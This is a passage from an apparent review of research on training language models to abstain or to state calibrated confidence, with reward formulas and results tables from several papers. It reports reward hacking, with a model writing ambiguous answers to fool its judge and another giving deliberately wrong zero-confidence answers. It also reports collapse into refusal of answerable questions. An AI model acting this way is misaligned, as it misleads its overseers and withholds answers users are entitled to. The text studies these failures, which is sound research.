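| Ternary reward | 44.4 / 18.8 | 31.0 / 20.5 | 37.6 / 14.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

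The best-known result is for Llama on CRAG with retrieval. Training with the ternary reward cut its wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its accuracy from 48.8% to 56.6%, while abstentions rose from about 8% to 24%. The binary reward raised accuracy further, to 60.3%, but 39.5% of answers were still wrong and the model almost never abstained. So the accuracy gain came from reinforcement learning in general, and the penalty reduced it. Averaged over the four tests, Llama's accuracy was about 8 points lower with the ternary reward than with the binary one, and its rate of wrong answers was 29 points lower.

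Without retrieval, the trained models were less accurate than even the untrained ones. Llama lost about a percentage point on average, but Qwen lost four, and its accuracy on MuSiQue dropped from 7.9% to 3.6%. Qwen also lost a point on average with retrieval. A smaller Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, lost seven points on CRAG (from 45.1% to 38.1%), although its wrong answers fell from 45.4% to 16.2%.

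The two arms differ only in the reward, so this is stronger evidence than the comparisons of released models that training for correctness alone suppresses abstention. Terven and colleagues found a similar difference in an early phase of their project, when they scored models with a penalty for errors. Training with that penalty produced higher scores than training for correctness alone for all three models on both question sets.

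Wei and colleagues also tested the models on hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. The model trained with the ternary reward abstained on 84.5% of these and got 15.5% wrong, while the binary version got nearly all of them wrong. Abstaining was nearly always the best available response, so these questions can't show whether the model abstains too often. Questions that offer two candidates, such as which of two things is larger, are better evidence that it doesn't. On those, its wrong answers fell from 39.8% before training to 16.5% after, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the improvement came from more correct answers.

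During training, abstentions became more common in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, and less common in groups that included a correct answer. Wei and colleagues generalise too broadly when they describe abstention as penalised in every group with a correct answer, since an abstention still gains in a group with one correct answer and four wrong ones.

They then varied the abstention reward for Llama on CRAG. The accuracy column follows from their other figures.

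| Abstention reward | Break-even point | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that an abstention reward of 0 is best, but their main score, accuracy minus the wrong-answer rate, also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention counts as half a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The sweep shows that the abstention reward matters, but not which value a developer should choose.

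The changes between rows give a rough check on the formula. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 should turn answers into abstentions where the model is between 50% and 75% sure. Abstentions rose by 9.7 points and correct answers fell by 6.1, so 63% of the lost answers had been correct, which is within that range. But when the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, only 13% of the lost answers had been correct, while the formula implies 25% to 50%. A close match would be surprising, because these are separate training runs whose accuracy may differ for other reasons.

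The *p* in the formula is the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, which may be lower than the chance that the answer is right. When the team replaced the language-model verifier with a simple rule, the model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. The rule probably rejected correct answers that were worded differently from the reference, which made the expected reward for answering lower than for abstaining.

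### Supervised training on uncertainty labels

Models can also learn abstention without reinforcement learning. In the original version of R-Tuning, the model first attempts every training question. Zhang, Diao and colleagues then add "I am sure" after the reference answer if the attempt was correct and "I am unsure" if it was not, and train the model to imitate these labelled answers. The model therefore still learns to give an answer, then say whether it is sure.

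Wei and colleagues used a different version of R-Tuning. They sampled 256 responses to each training question and, if none was correct, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". Supervised training therefore taught the model to answer any question it had got right even once, which will often happen by luck in 256 attempts with 50 web pages to draw on. This puts the threshold for answering near zero accuracy, compared with 50% for the ternary reward. The low threshold may explain why Llama gave 48.8% wrong answers with retrieval after R-Tuning.

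Without retrieval, R-Tuning instead made Qwen abstain too often. The model abstained on about 79% of questions, and its accuracy fell to 9.8%, less than half what it had been. The ternary reward produced a similar wrong-answer rate with almost twice as many correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unlike the training data, the R-Tuned model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with the ternary reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

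Fixed labels also go out of date, because they record what the model knew before training. In GRPO, fresh rollouts show what it can do now. Wei and colleagues tried adding the labels to GRPO, giving 1 for an abstention on questions labelled as unknown and −1 for any other response to them. This improved results with the binary reward, but lowered the average score with the ternary reward from 25.6 to 23.2.

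### When the model never tries abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on two smaller models, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. For MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, they added "I Don't Know" to the four possible answers. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

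| Abstention reward | Break-even point | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 45 / 7 / 49 | 65 / 7 / 27 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 0 / 51 | 61 / 0 / 39 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 7 / 46 | 60 / 7 / 33 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 78 / 6 | 56 / 16 / 27 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 100 / 0 | 48 / 41 / 10 |

Jha and colleagues recommend moderate rewards, between about −0.25 and 0.3, which they say reduce errors without severely harming accuracy, but the figures for Qwen are less encouraging. At −0.25 and 0, its error rate was close to or above its rate before training when "I Don't Know" was an option. At 0.3, its error rate was 17 percentage points lower, but so was its rate of correct answers.

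Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstentions makes sense given its accuracy of about 47%. If the model can't tell which questions it is likely to get right, it should always answer when the break-even point is 37.5% and never answer when it is 50%. The test set had only around 100 questions, so differences of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance.

The open-ended problems in the MATH dataset went differently. With an abstention reward of −0.25, Granite's accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, and its errors fell accordingly, but it never abstained. It had abstained on only 0.03% of these problems before training. At that rate, only about one group of eight rollouts in 400 would contain an abstention for GRPO to reinforce. On MedMCQA, where it abstained 6.6% of the time, about two groups in five would contain one. (Both figures assume that abstentions are spread evenly over the questions.)

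Jha and colleagues first ran supervised training in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", so that reinforcement learning would have abstentions to reinforce. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, Granite got 35% of MATH problems right, abstained on 39%, and got 26% wrong, roughly half its error rate before any training. Reinforcement learning alone had produced 66% right and 34% wrong, so adding the supervised step reduced errors by 8 percentage points and correct answers by 31. It also lowered the share of attempted answers that were right from 66% to 57%.

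Choosing the "I don't know" examples from questions the model had got wrong, as R-Tuning does, worked even worse, with 21% correct and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the supervised stage, which left the model abstaining in about 60% of its answers, too many for it to recover from.

### Raising the price of an error

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) present Reinforced Hesitation, which keeps the abstention reward at 0 and varies the penalty, λ. They trained a separate model for each penalty, using Qwen3.5-4B for the two hardest levels of MATH and Qwen3-1.7B for MedMCQA. Each cell again gives the percentages correct, abstained and wrong.

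| Penalty λ | Break-even point | MATH | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5 / 0.1 / 11.4 | 50.1 / 0.0 / 49.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6 / 6.1 / 6.3 | 31.9 / 46.2 / 21.9 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8 / 8.2 / 6.1 | 15.9 / 78.9 / 5.2 |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8 / 13.0 / 5.2 | 6.3 / 92.8 / 0.9 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9 / 34.4 / 2.8 | abstained on 99.6% |

On MATH, a penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the medical questions, it removed more than half of the wrong answers but also more than a third of the correct ones. The maths model solved most problems reliably, so its abstentions could fall mainly on the rest. The medical model was initially right only half the time, and its confidence seldom met a high threshold. The number of correct answers lost to a given penalty therefore depends on how reliably the model can answer questions on the subject.

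The penalty stated in the prompt does not explain these results. Before penalty training, raising it from 1 to 5 changed the medical model's abstention rate only slightly, from 6.6% to 5.9%.

Mohamadi and colleagues checked whether the models were abstaining on the right questions by giving the declined questions to the model trained without a penalty. That model was right 33.6% of the time on the 154 MATH problems that the λ = 1 model mostly declined, far below its overall 88.5%. It was right 75.2% of the time on the 878 that the λ = 10 model mostly declined. Abstaining on those 878 still scored better on average, because under a penalty of 10 a model gains from answering only when it is more than 91% likely to be right, but users would have lost answers that were probably correct.

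They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of them wrong. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 cut this to a few percent or less, and the model abstained mostly on the harder puzzles. With a penalty of 10, abstentions on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 of training and then fell to 10%, so a run stopped at that point would have looked like a failure. With a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering.

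Training on the puzzles may have partly taught the model when to stop writing. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), and before training about 90% of attempts at hard puzzles exceeded that limit. An unfinished response was penalized more heavily than a wrong answer, and the prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model could not finish in time. In a sample of 44 abstentions, 59% cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long", while only 23% described the puzzle as too hard.

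To avoid needing a separate model for each penalty, the team also trained a single model on MATH, stating the penalty in the prompt and varying it from question to question. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models, and it behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty of 3.6. This is a setback for Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics, which rely on models adjusting to the stated penalty.

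Another option is to ask the most cautious model first and pass the question to a less cautious one each time the answer is "I don't know". On MATH, the full sequence of five models got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong. That is only slightly better than the model with no penalty alone, because that model still answered every question the others declined. Leaving it out gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, close to what the λ = 1 model achieved alone.

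### Leaving the decision to a separate filter

A lower wrong-answer rate doesn't show that a model has learned when to abstain, since withholding answers at random also lowers it. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore compared methods at the same answer rate. They took the model from before TruthRL training, estimated its confidence in each answer, and withheld the least confident answers until it answered as many questions as the trained model.

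When a simple confidence estimate based on the probability of the answer's text decided which answers to withhold, 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong. Of the original answers to questions that the trained model declined, 84.3% were wrong. A better estimate, which samples several answers and measures how far they agree in meaning, raised the share of withheld answers that were wrong to 84.6%, so the trained model was no better than this estimate at choosing when to abstain. The trained model still had a lower error rate among the questions it answered, because training had improved the answers themselves by about five percentage points.

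This suggested training for accuracy alone and filtering the answers afterwards. The team used a binary reward, then a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to judge whether an answer is correct. When the methods answered the same share of questions, the error rate among those answers was on average 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL and 8.1 points lower than with R-Tuning. The advantage over TruthRL is small, and the filter did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons, but its threshold can be changed without retraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that TruthRL's answer rate barely changed when they retrained it with other abstention rewards, whereas it changed by 18 points in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

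Terven and colleagues also got better results with a filter. They trained Qwen3-14B on 504 TriviaQA questions with several versions of a penalised reward, and tested it at confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. Before training, the model answered 79% of the test questions even when the prompt stated the threshold, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning cut the share of questions it answered to 28–46%, depending on the version of the reward, and the share of its answers that were wrong to 22–31%. Tying the penalty to the stated threshold was not reliably better than a fixed penalty across three repeats of the training.

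A filter, which was a separate copy of the model trained only to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, let through 31% of answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. The filter was trained on 2,000 questions, so comparing it with reinforcement learning is not entirely fair. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the filter and all the reinforcement learning versions scored below zero on average, while a model that never answered would have scored zero.

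## Preventing collapse into refusal

Training with a penalty for errors sometimes produces a model that declines every question. This can be the best policy under the reward, as it was on medical questions when the models' accuracy was well below the break-even point. In a collapse into refusal, by contrast, the model stops answering even questions that it gets right often enough to score better by answering, and then has no rewards left to learn from.

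### How abstention takes over

*KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions without a search tool. Before training, the model answered 39% of the questions correctly and 55% wrongly, and abstained on 6%. Many groups of eight rollouts from such a model contain no correct answer. With a ternary reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention gives the abstention an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38, so training makes abstaining more likely.

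Because such a group has only two reward values, the size of the abstention reward does not affect the advantage. An abstention reward of 0.05, with wrong answers at 0, would also produce an advantage of +2.65.

Abstaining then spreads to other questions, because the same parameters produce "I don't know" whatever the question. As abstentions replace answers, fewer groups contain a correct answer, and abstaining earns the highest reward in more of them. Eventually every rollout abstains and learning stops. The training curve looks like progress because the average reward rises throughout. A model that is right 39% of the time and wrong 55% of the time averages −0.16, while one that always abstains averages 0.

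In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Xujun Che, Yuchen Yuan and colleagues showed that training on hard questions can make a model stop answering easy ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions it answered well and questions it answered badly, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. On 500 other questions that the model was good at, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, it still got 94–97% of these questions right. When the team removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

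Che and colleagues proved that the pull from the usual penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model fades along with the reward gradient, so the penalty does little to reverse a collapse. If the model answers with probability *a*, both the pull and the reward gradient contain the factor *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. At the end of a collapsed run, the reward gradient was 0 and the pull was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the control still had a reward gradient of 108. Discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones, a common way to speed up training, does not help either, because each update uses more rollouts but the average push per rollout stays the same.

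One of Che and colleagues' runs, with a 7-billion-parameter model, recovered from the collapse, which Gao and colleagues call irreversible. The model collapsed by the tenth update, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 more, and had returned to a median answer probability of 1.0 by the end. Few training runs last that long, and Gao and colleagues' runs went through at most 300 batches.

Che and colleagues built their mixture to trigger the collapse and required their model to begin each response with a marker for either answering or refusing. They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its data did not meet their condition for it, which is that answering everything loses points. The figures from Wei and colleagues fit this explanation for Llama on CRAG with retrieval, where the model started out right more often than wrong.

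Withholding the reward for abstaining does not prevent an early drift toward refusal. In *KnowRL* (2025), refusals rose at first even when each one received a reward of −1, because wrong answers were also penalized. The model later turned to guessing.

### Estimating the knowledge boundary from the rollouts

To find out what drives the drift, Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question from Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most of the groups that contained an abstention and at least one other kind of response had only wrong answers and abstentions. With the fixed ternary reward, accuracy fell early in training at all three batch sizes they tried, and at the smallest, 64 questions, the model reached 100% abstention.

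In KARL, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, but the reward for abstaining depends on the group of eight responses. If at least one is correct, the question counts as inside the model's knowledge boundary and an abstention earns −1. If none is correct, an abstention earns 1. In a group with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is −0.58, compared with +0.44 under the fixed ternary reward.

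This reward alone would not stop the early drift, because groups without a correct answer favour abstaining just as strongly as before. KARL therefore phases in the new reward. In the first half of training, half of the questions use a correctness-only reward, under which a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect. The other half use the new reward, to preserve the model's ability to abstain. In the second half, all questions use the new reward.

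The table gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions that the team did not train on.

| | Llama, NaturalQuestions | Llama, BioASQ | Qwen, NaturalQuestions | Qwen, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 | 43.2 / 21.8 / 35.0 |
| Correctness-only reward | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 66.0 / 0.0 / 34.0 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 | 60.7 / 0.0 / 39.3 |
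| Fixed ternary reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 | 25.2 / 67.8 / 7.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 | 43.0 / 35.2 / 21.8 |

Models trained with KARL answered more questions than those trained with the fixed ternary reward, giving more correct answers and more wrong ones. For Llama, 60% of the additional answers were correct on NaturalQuestions and 77% on BioASQ. For Qwen on NaturalQuestions, only 43% were correct, so anyone who gives equal weight to errors and correct answers would prefer the fixed reward there.

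Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a reliability score that simplifies to 1 minus the wrong-answer rate minus the square of the abstention rate. An extra abstention barely lowers this score when the model rarely abstains, but lowers it more than an extra wrong answer does once the model abstains on over half the questions. The score therefore penalizes the fixed ternary reward heavily, but the ranking doesn't depend on this choice of score. KARL beat the fixed reward in seven of eight comparisons (two models on four datasets) by this score, and also in seven of eight by correct answers minus wrong ones.

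The results depended on both the reward schedule and the choice of training questions. Using the new reward from the start left Llama with 36.0% correct on NaturalQuestions, lower than before training. Using the correctness-only reward for the first half eliminated abstentions, and they did not return in the second half because no rollout contained one. After training on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, Llama abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

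A single lucky guess places a question inside the boundary. If the model is right once in ten attempts, a group of four answers has a 34% chance of containing a correct one, a group of eight 57% and a group of sixteen 81%. With groups of four, KARL's abstention rate rose to 56.8% and its accuracy fell to 32.2%, although increasing the group size from eight to sixteen changed little. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the same test with groups of sixteen, after a short supervised stage. They describe the boundary as an estimate that depends on the current model, the group size and the sampling settings.

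Gao and colleagues also found a form of reward hacking. When a language model judged whether each response was correct, wrong or an abstention, the trained model learned to write ambiguous responses, which the judge could count as correct if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they did not. The team then used a simple rule to detect phrases such as "I don't know" and sent only the remaining responses to the judge.

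*TIAR* uses the group's success rate in place of a yes-or-no test. It keeps the fixed ternary rewards but adds 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of each abstention, where *p* is the share of attempted answers that are correct. Adding this term to the reward instead would raise the group mean on hard questions and weaken the signal from a rare correct answer. The gains are small, with TIAR beating the fixed ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets in a single training run. The adjustment is positive only when *p* is below 50%, where the fixed reward already favours abstaining, so the threshold doesn't change. In a group with no correct answers, it adds a full point to the advantage of each abstention, which strengthens the push towards abstaining that KARL's schedule is meant to limit.

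### Delaying the reward for abstaining

KARL switches reward halfway through training, regardless of what the model has learned. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the switch on progress on a small validation set. It trains search agents, which issue search queries over several steps before answering. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a reward of 0.5 for every "I don't know" led to 53.1% abstentions and 30.6% accuracy. Giving that reward only in groups without a correct answer led to 35.2% abstentions and 37.8% accuracy.

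The full method also withholds the reward early in training unless abstentions fall below 5%. It gives the full reward once the validation score stops improving, for example after five steps without a gain. Even then, it gives none on questions where the rollouts produce many different answers, since the model may still be exploring. The agent then abstained on 16.8% of questions and got 44.8% right, almost as many as after training for correctness alone (45.1%). Of the questions it attempted, the share it got right rose from 45% to 53%. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger versions, with slightly bigger losses of accuracy.

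### Adjusting the reward to each question

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, also trained a search agent, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention a fixed amount between 0 and 1. With an abstention reward of 0.05, the model should answer whenever it is more than 5% likely to be right. But when they trained it without a supervised stage, it refused 99.9% of the questions. If a group of attempts at a question contains no correct answer, only the order of the rewards matters, so even a small abstention reward favors refusing, which is also much easier than completing a search.

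They also tried a correctness-only reward with unanswerable questions mixed into the training data, much as Song and colleagues had done for maths. When they trained from scratch with 30% unanswerable questions, the model refused 52.2% of the test questions and accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. When they used the same share after a supervised warm-up, the model refused only 1.8%.

Their own method, AWA-RL, sets a separate abstention reward for each question. Before the main training, a version of the model that does not abstain attempts every training question, which gives an estimate *p* of its chance of being right. The abstention reward is then

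$$r = 1 - p^{\gamma} - \text{correction}$$

where γ, the "courage factor", is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Smaller values lower the reward for abstaining. At γ = 0.2, a question with *p* = 0.1 has an abstention reward of 0.37 before the correction, and one with *p* = 0.9 has a reward of 0.02.

The correction compares the share of refusals in each batch with the share that the estimates predict, which is the average of 1 − *p*^γ. If the model refuses too often, the correction moves the abstention reward toward −1. If it refuses too rarely, the reward moves toward 1. Suppose the predicted share is 30% and the actual share is 65%, halfway from 30% to 100%. The reward then moves halfway to −1, so a reward of 0.4 becomes −0.3. The team smooths the correction over successive batches to reduce the effect of random variation.

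Answering still earns 1 with probability *p*, so without the correction it pays when *p* is greater than 1 − *p*^γ. The break-even point solves

$$p + p^{\gamma} = 1$$

which gives 0.5 at γ = 1 and about 0.245 at γ = 0.2. The paper instead treats *p*^γ as the expected reward for answering, which would put the break-even point at γ = 0.2 near 3%. The true figure is also approximate, because the team gave an additional reward for citing the right documents.

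The table again gives the percentages correct, abstained and wrong, averaged over three question sets. The wrong-answer rates follow from the other two figures.

| Abstention reward | Break-even point | From scratch | After warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 49.3 / 1.7 / 49.0 | 55.2 / 1.2 / 43.6 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 5% | 0.0 / 99.9 / 0.1 | |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 20% | 0.0 / 92.1 / 7.9 | 48.8 / 23.9 / 27.3 |
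| Fixed at 0.4 | 40% | | 46.9 / 33.8 / 19.3 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 50% | 32.2 / 36.0 / 31.8 | 45.8 / 38.3 / 15.9 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 38% | 38.1 / 39.5 / 22.4 | 48.4 / 30.6 / 21.0 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 24.5% | 45.9 / 24.6 / 29.5 | 52.9 / 19.2 / 27.9 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.125 | 19% | 48.7 / 10.4 / 40.9 | 54.5 / 12.5 / 33.0 |

With γ = 0.2 after warm-up, precision (the share of attempted answers that were right) rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while average accuracy fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. The drop came from one of the three question sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy fell from 59.1% to 50.8%. Accuracy rose slightly on the other two.

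In training from scratch, a fixed reward of 0.2 and AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 have similar break-even points, yet the fixed reward produced 92% refusals and no correct answers, while AWA-RL produced 25% refusals. The correction probably explains most of the difference. In a group without a correct answer, 1 − *p*^γ is positive and so favours abstaining as strongly as a fixed 0.05 does. Only the correction can take the reward for abstaining below zero, so that training discourages it. With a predicted refusal share of 30% and a reward of 0.4, this happens once the model refuses more than half the questions. Zhang, Fan and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, as they report no run without the correction. The correction also means that training sometimes rewards a wrong answer more than an abstention.

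After warm-up, AWA-RL had a smaller advantage over a fixed reward. With γ = 0.2, it produced about as many wrong answers as a fixed reward of 0.2, but its score for correct answers was four points higher. At higher abstention rates, the two methods were about equal. A fixed reward of 0.4 and AWA-RL with γ = 0.5 both scored between 27 and 28 on correct answers minus wrong ones.

### What a supervised warm-up should contain

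Zhang, Fan and colleagues warmed up their model by training it on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. Afterwards, fixed abstention rewards from 0.2 to 0.8 no longer caused collapse, presumably because more groups contained a correct answer. But the warmed-up model never abstained on the test questions. This may be why adding unanswerable questions had so little effect, since there were few refusals to reinforce and refusing an ordinary question still earned no reward. Including refusals in 10–30% of the warm-up examples, without reinforcement learning, raised the abstention rate to only 11–13%.

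Training on too many "I don't know" examples can cause a lasting loss of accuracy. Jha and colleagues tried twelve abstention rewards on Granite after its R-Tuning-style warm-up on MATH. With a reward of −0.25, the model abstained on 81% of problems. With a reward of −0.95, it abstained on only 5%, but it got just 25% right, compared with 46% before any training. Reinforcement learning had removed most of the refusals without restoring the lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues saw a similar loss when they trained a search agent only on examples of correct answers and justified refusals. It scored 24.5% on HotpotQA, against 51.5% for the same model with a prompt alone.

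The same kind of warm-up had a very different effect on Granite on the medical questions in MedMCQA. Granite abstained on 4–8% of questions at every reward from −0.5 to 0.1, whereas reinforcement learning alone had made it abstain on most of them at a reward of 0. The warm-up prevented the collapse, but 45–49% of the answers were still wrong. Jha and colleagues suggest limiting "I don't know" to about 20–30% of the warm-up examples, but have not yet tested this.

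### Costs of following the model's success rate

AWA-RL needs an extra pass over the training questions to estimate *p*, which Zhang, Fan and colleagues consider worthwhile. However, the estimates become outdated as the model learns to search better, and the batch correction adjusts only the overall refusal rate. KARL and BAPO avoid the extra pass by using the rollouts that training already produces, but the handful of attempts gives only a rough estimate.

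Developers also have to choose γ by hand, and the best value depends on the model and the questions. In the runs after warm-up, raising it from 0.125 to 1 tripled the abstention rate. Zhang, Fan and colleagues picked 0.2 because it gave the highest combined score for accuracy and precision. A developer more concerned about errors would choose a higher γ.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues also warn that the method could make access to information less equal. Language models tend to know less about minority cultures, under-represented groups and subjects documented mainly in less common languages. Low success rates on these topics lead to higher rewards for abstaining, so agents may answer "not enough information" more often to people who ask about them. The experiments did not measure this. The same risk applies to KARL and BAPO, which also reward abstention where the model fails, and average abstention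 rates would not reveal it. Zhang, Fan and colleagues recommend checking for such differences across topics and groups of users when deploying these agents.

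## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

A model trained to say "I don't know" applies a threshold that its developers set during training, but people need different thresholds. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about the load limit of a footbridge. That might be good enough for someone writing a quiz, but not for someone about to drive a van across. If the model abstains, the quiz writer loses a useful answer, but if it answers without stating its confidence, it misleads the driver. If the model states its 70% confidence with the answer, and that figure is accurate, each person can decide whether to rely on it, or an app can hide every answer below a level the user has chosen. One model can then serve every threshold, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues had to train a separate model for each penalty.

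### Two ways for confidence to be wrong

A model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence, 20% of the time when it states 20%, and so on. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

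Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get five right. The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A lower score is better.

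| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on everything | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% on the five right answers, 60% on the five wrong ones | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.185 |
| 80% on five answers (four right), 20% on five (one right) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. The second ranks its answers perfectly, but a user who accepts anything above 50% would accept all five errors. The third has the best Brier score because it does reasonably well at both calibration and ranking.

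### The RLCR reward

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking forecasts, is a proper scoring rule. This is a formula for scoring stated probabilities under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined it with the ordinary reward for correct answers. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and the reward is

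$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

In the last form, the term (*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for misstating confidence. It is zero when *q* = *p*, so the model earns the most by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, its expected reward is 0.09 when it states 30% and 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27 when it states 90%.

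The best attainable reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. The formula that Damani and colleagues give for the expected reward of an honest model simplifies to the same *p*². (Their general proof drops a term in its last line, but the result it states is correct.)

RLCR still rewards guessing when the model states its confidence honestly. At *p* = 0.3, such a guess earns 0.09 on average, while a reply that is certain to be wrong, such as "I don't know", earns at most 0. The reward discourages presenting a guess as knowledge. An RLCR model can therefore give as many false answers as before, and users benefit from the confidence stated with them.

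### When a confidence reward pays for wrong answers

A model can always achieve perfect calibration by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Under RLCR this earns 0, which is never more than *p*². Other combinations of correctness and confidence rewards lack this protection.

The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives ln *q* for a correct answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. If a correct answer also earns 1, the best expected reward is

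$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The table compares this with RLCR and with a variant that doubles the weight of the Brier term. The variant's best expected reward is 2*p*² − *p*. A reply that is certain to be wrong and is given with zero confidence earns 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier term doubled | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
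| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, a model that is less than about 65% likely to be right does better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Doubling the Brier term has the same effect when the model is less than 50% likely to be right.

A larger reward for correctness fixes the Brier version but can never completely fix the logarithmic one. When an unlikely answer turns out to be right, the model loses points for having stated low confidence. The Brier score limits that loss to 1, so a correctness reward of 1 always offsets it. The logarithmic loss grows without limit as the confidence approaches zero, so for any fixed correctness reward, some questions are so hard that answering them properly doesn't raise the model's average reward.

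Damani and colleagues confirmed this on a toy task in which the model had to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution after seeing at most five draws. The model could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, it learned to do this nearly every time, which gave it 0% accuracy and perfect calibration. With RLCR, it got 34.4% right. On real questions from HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version got 59.5% right, against 62.1% for RLCR, and the researchers saw no sign of reward hacking.

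*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later found that it does occur on real questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward on several datasets, including a version of HotpotQA with two source passages removed at random from each question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

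| | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, passages removed, easy | HotpotQA, passages removed, hard | HotpotQA, complete |
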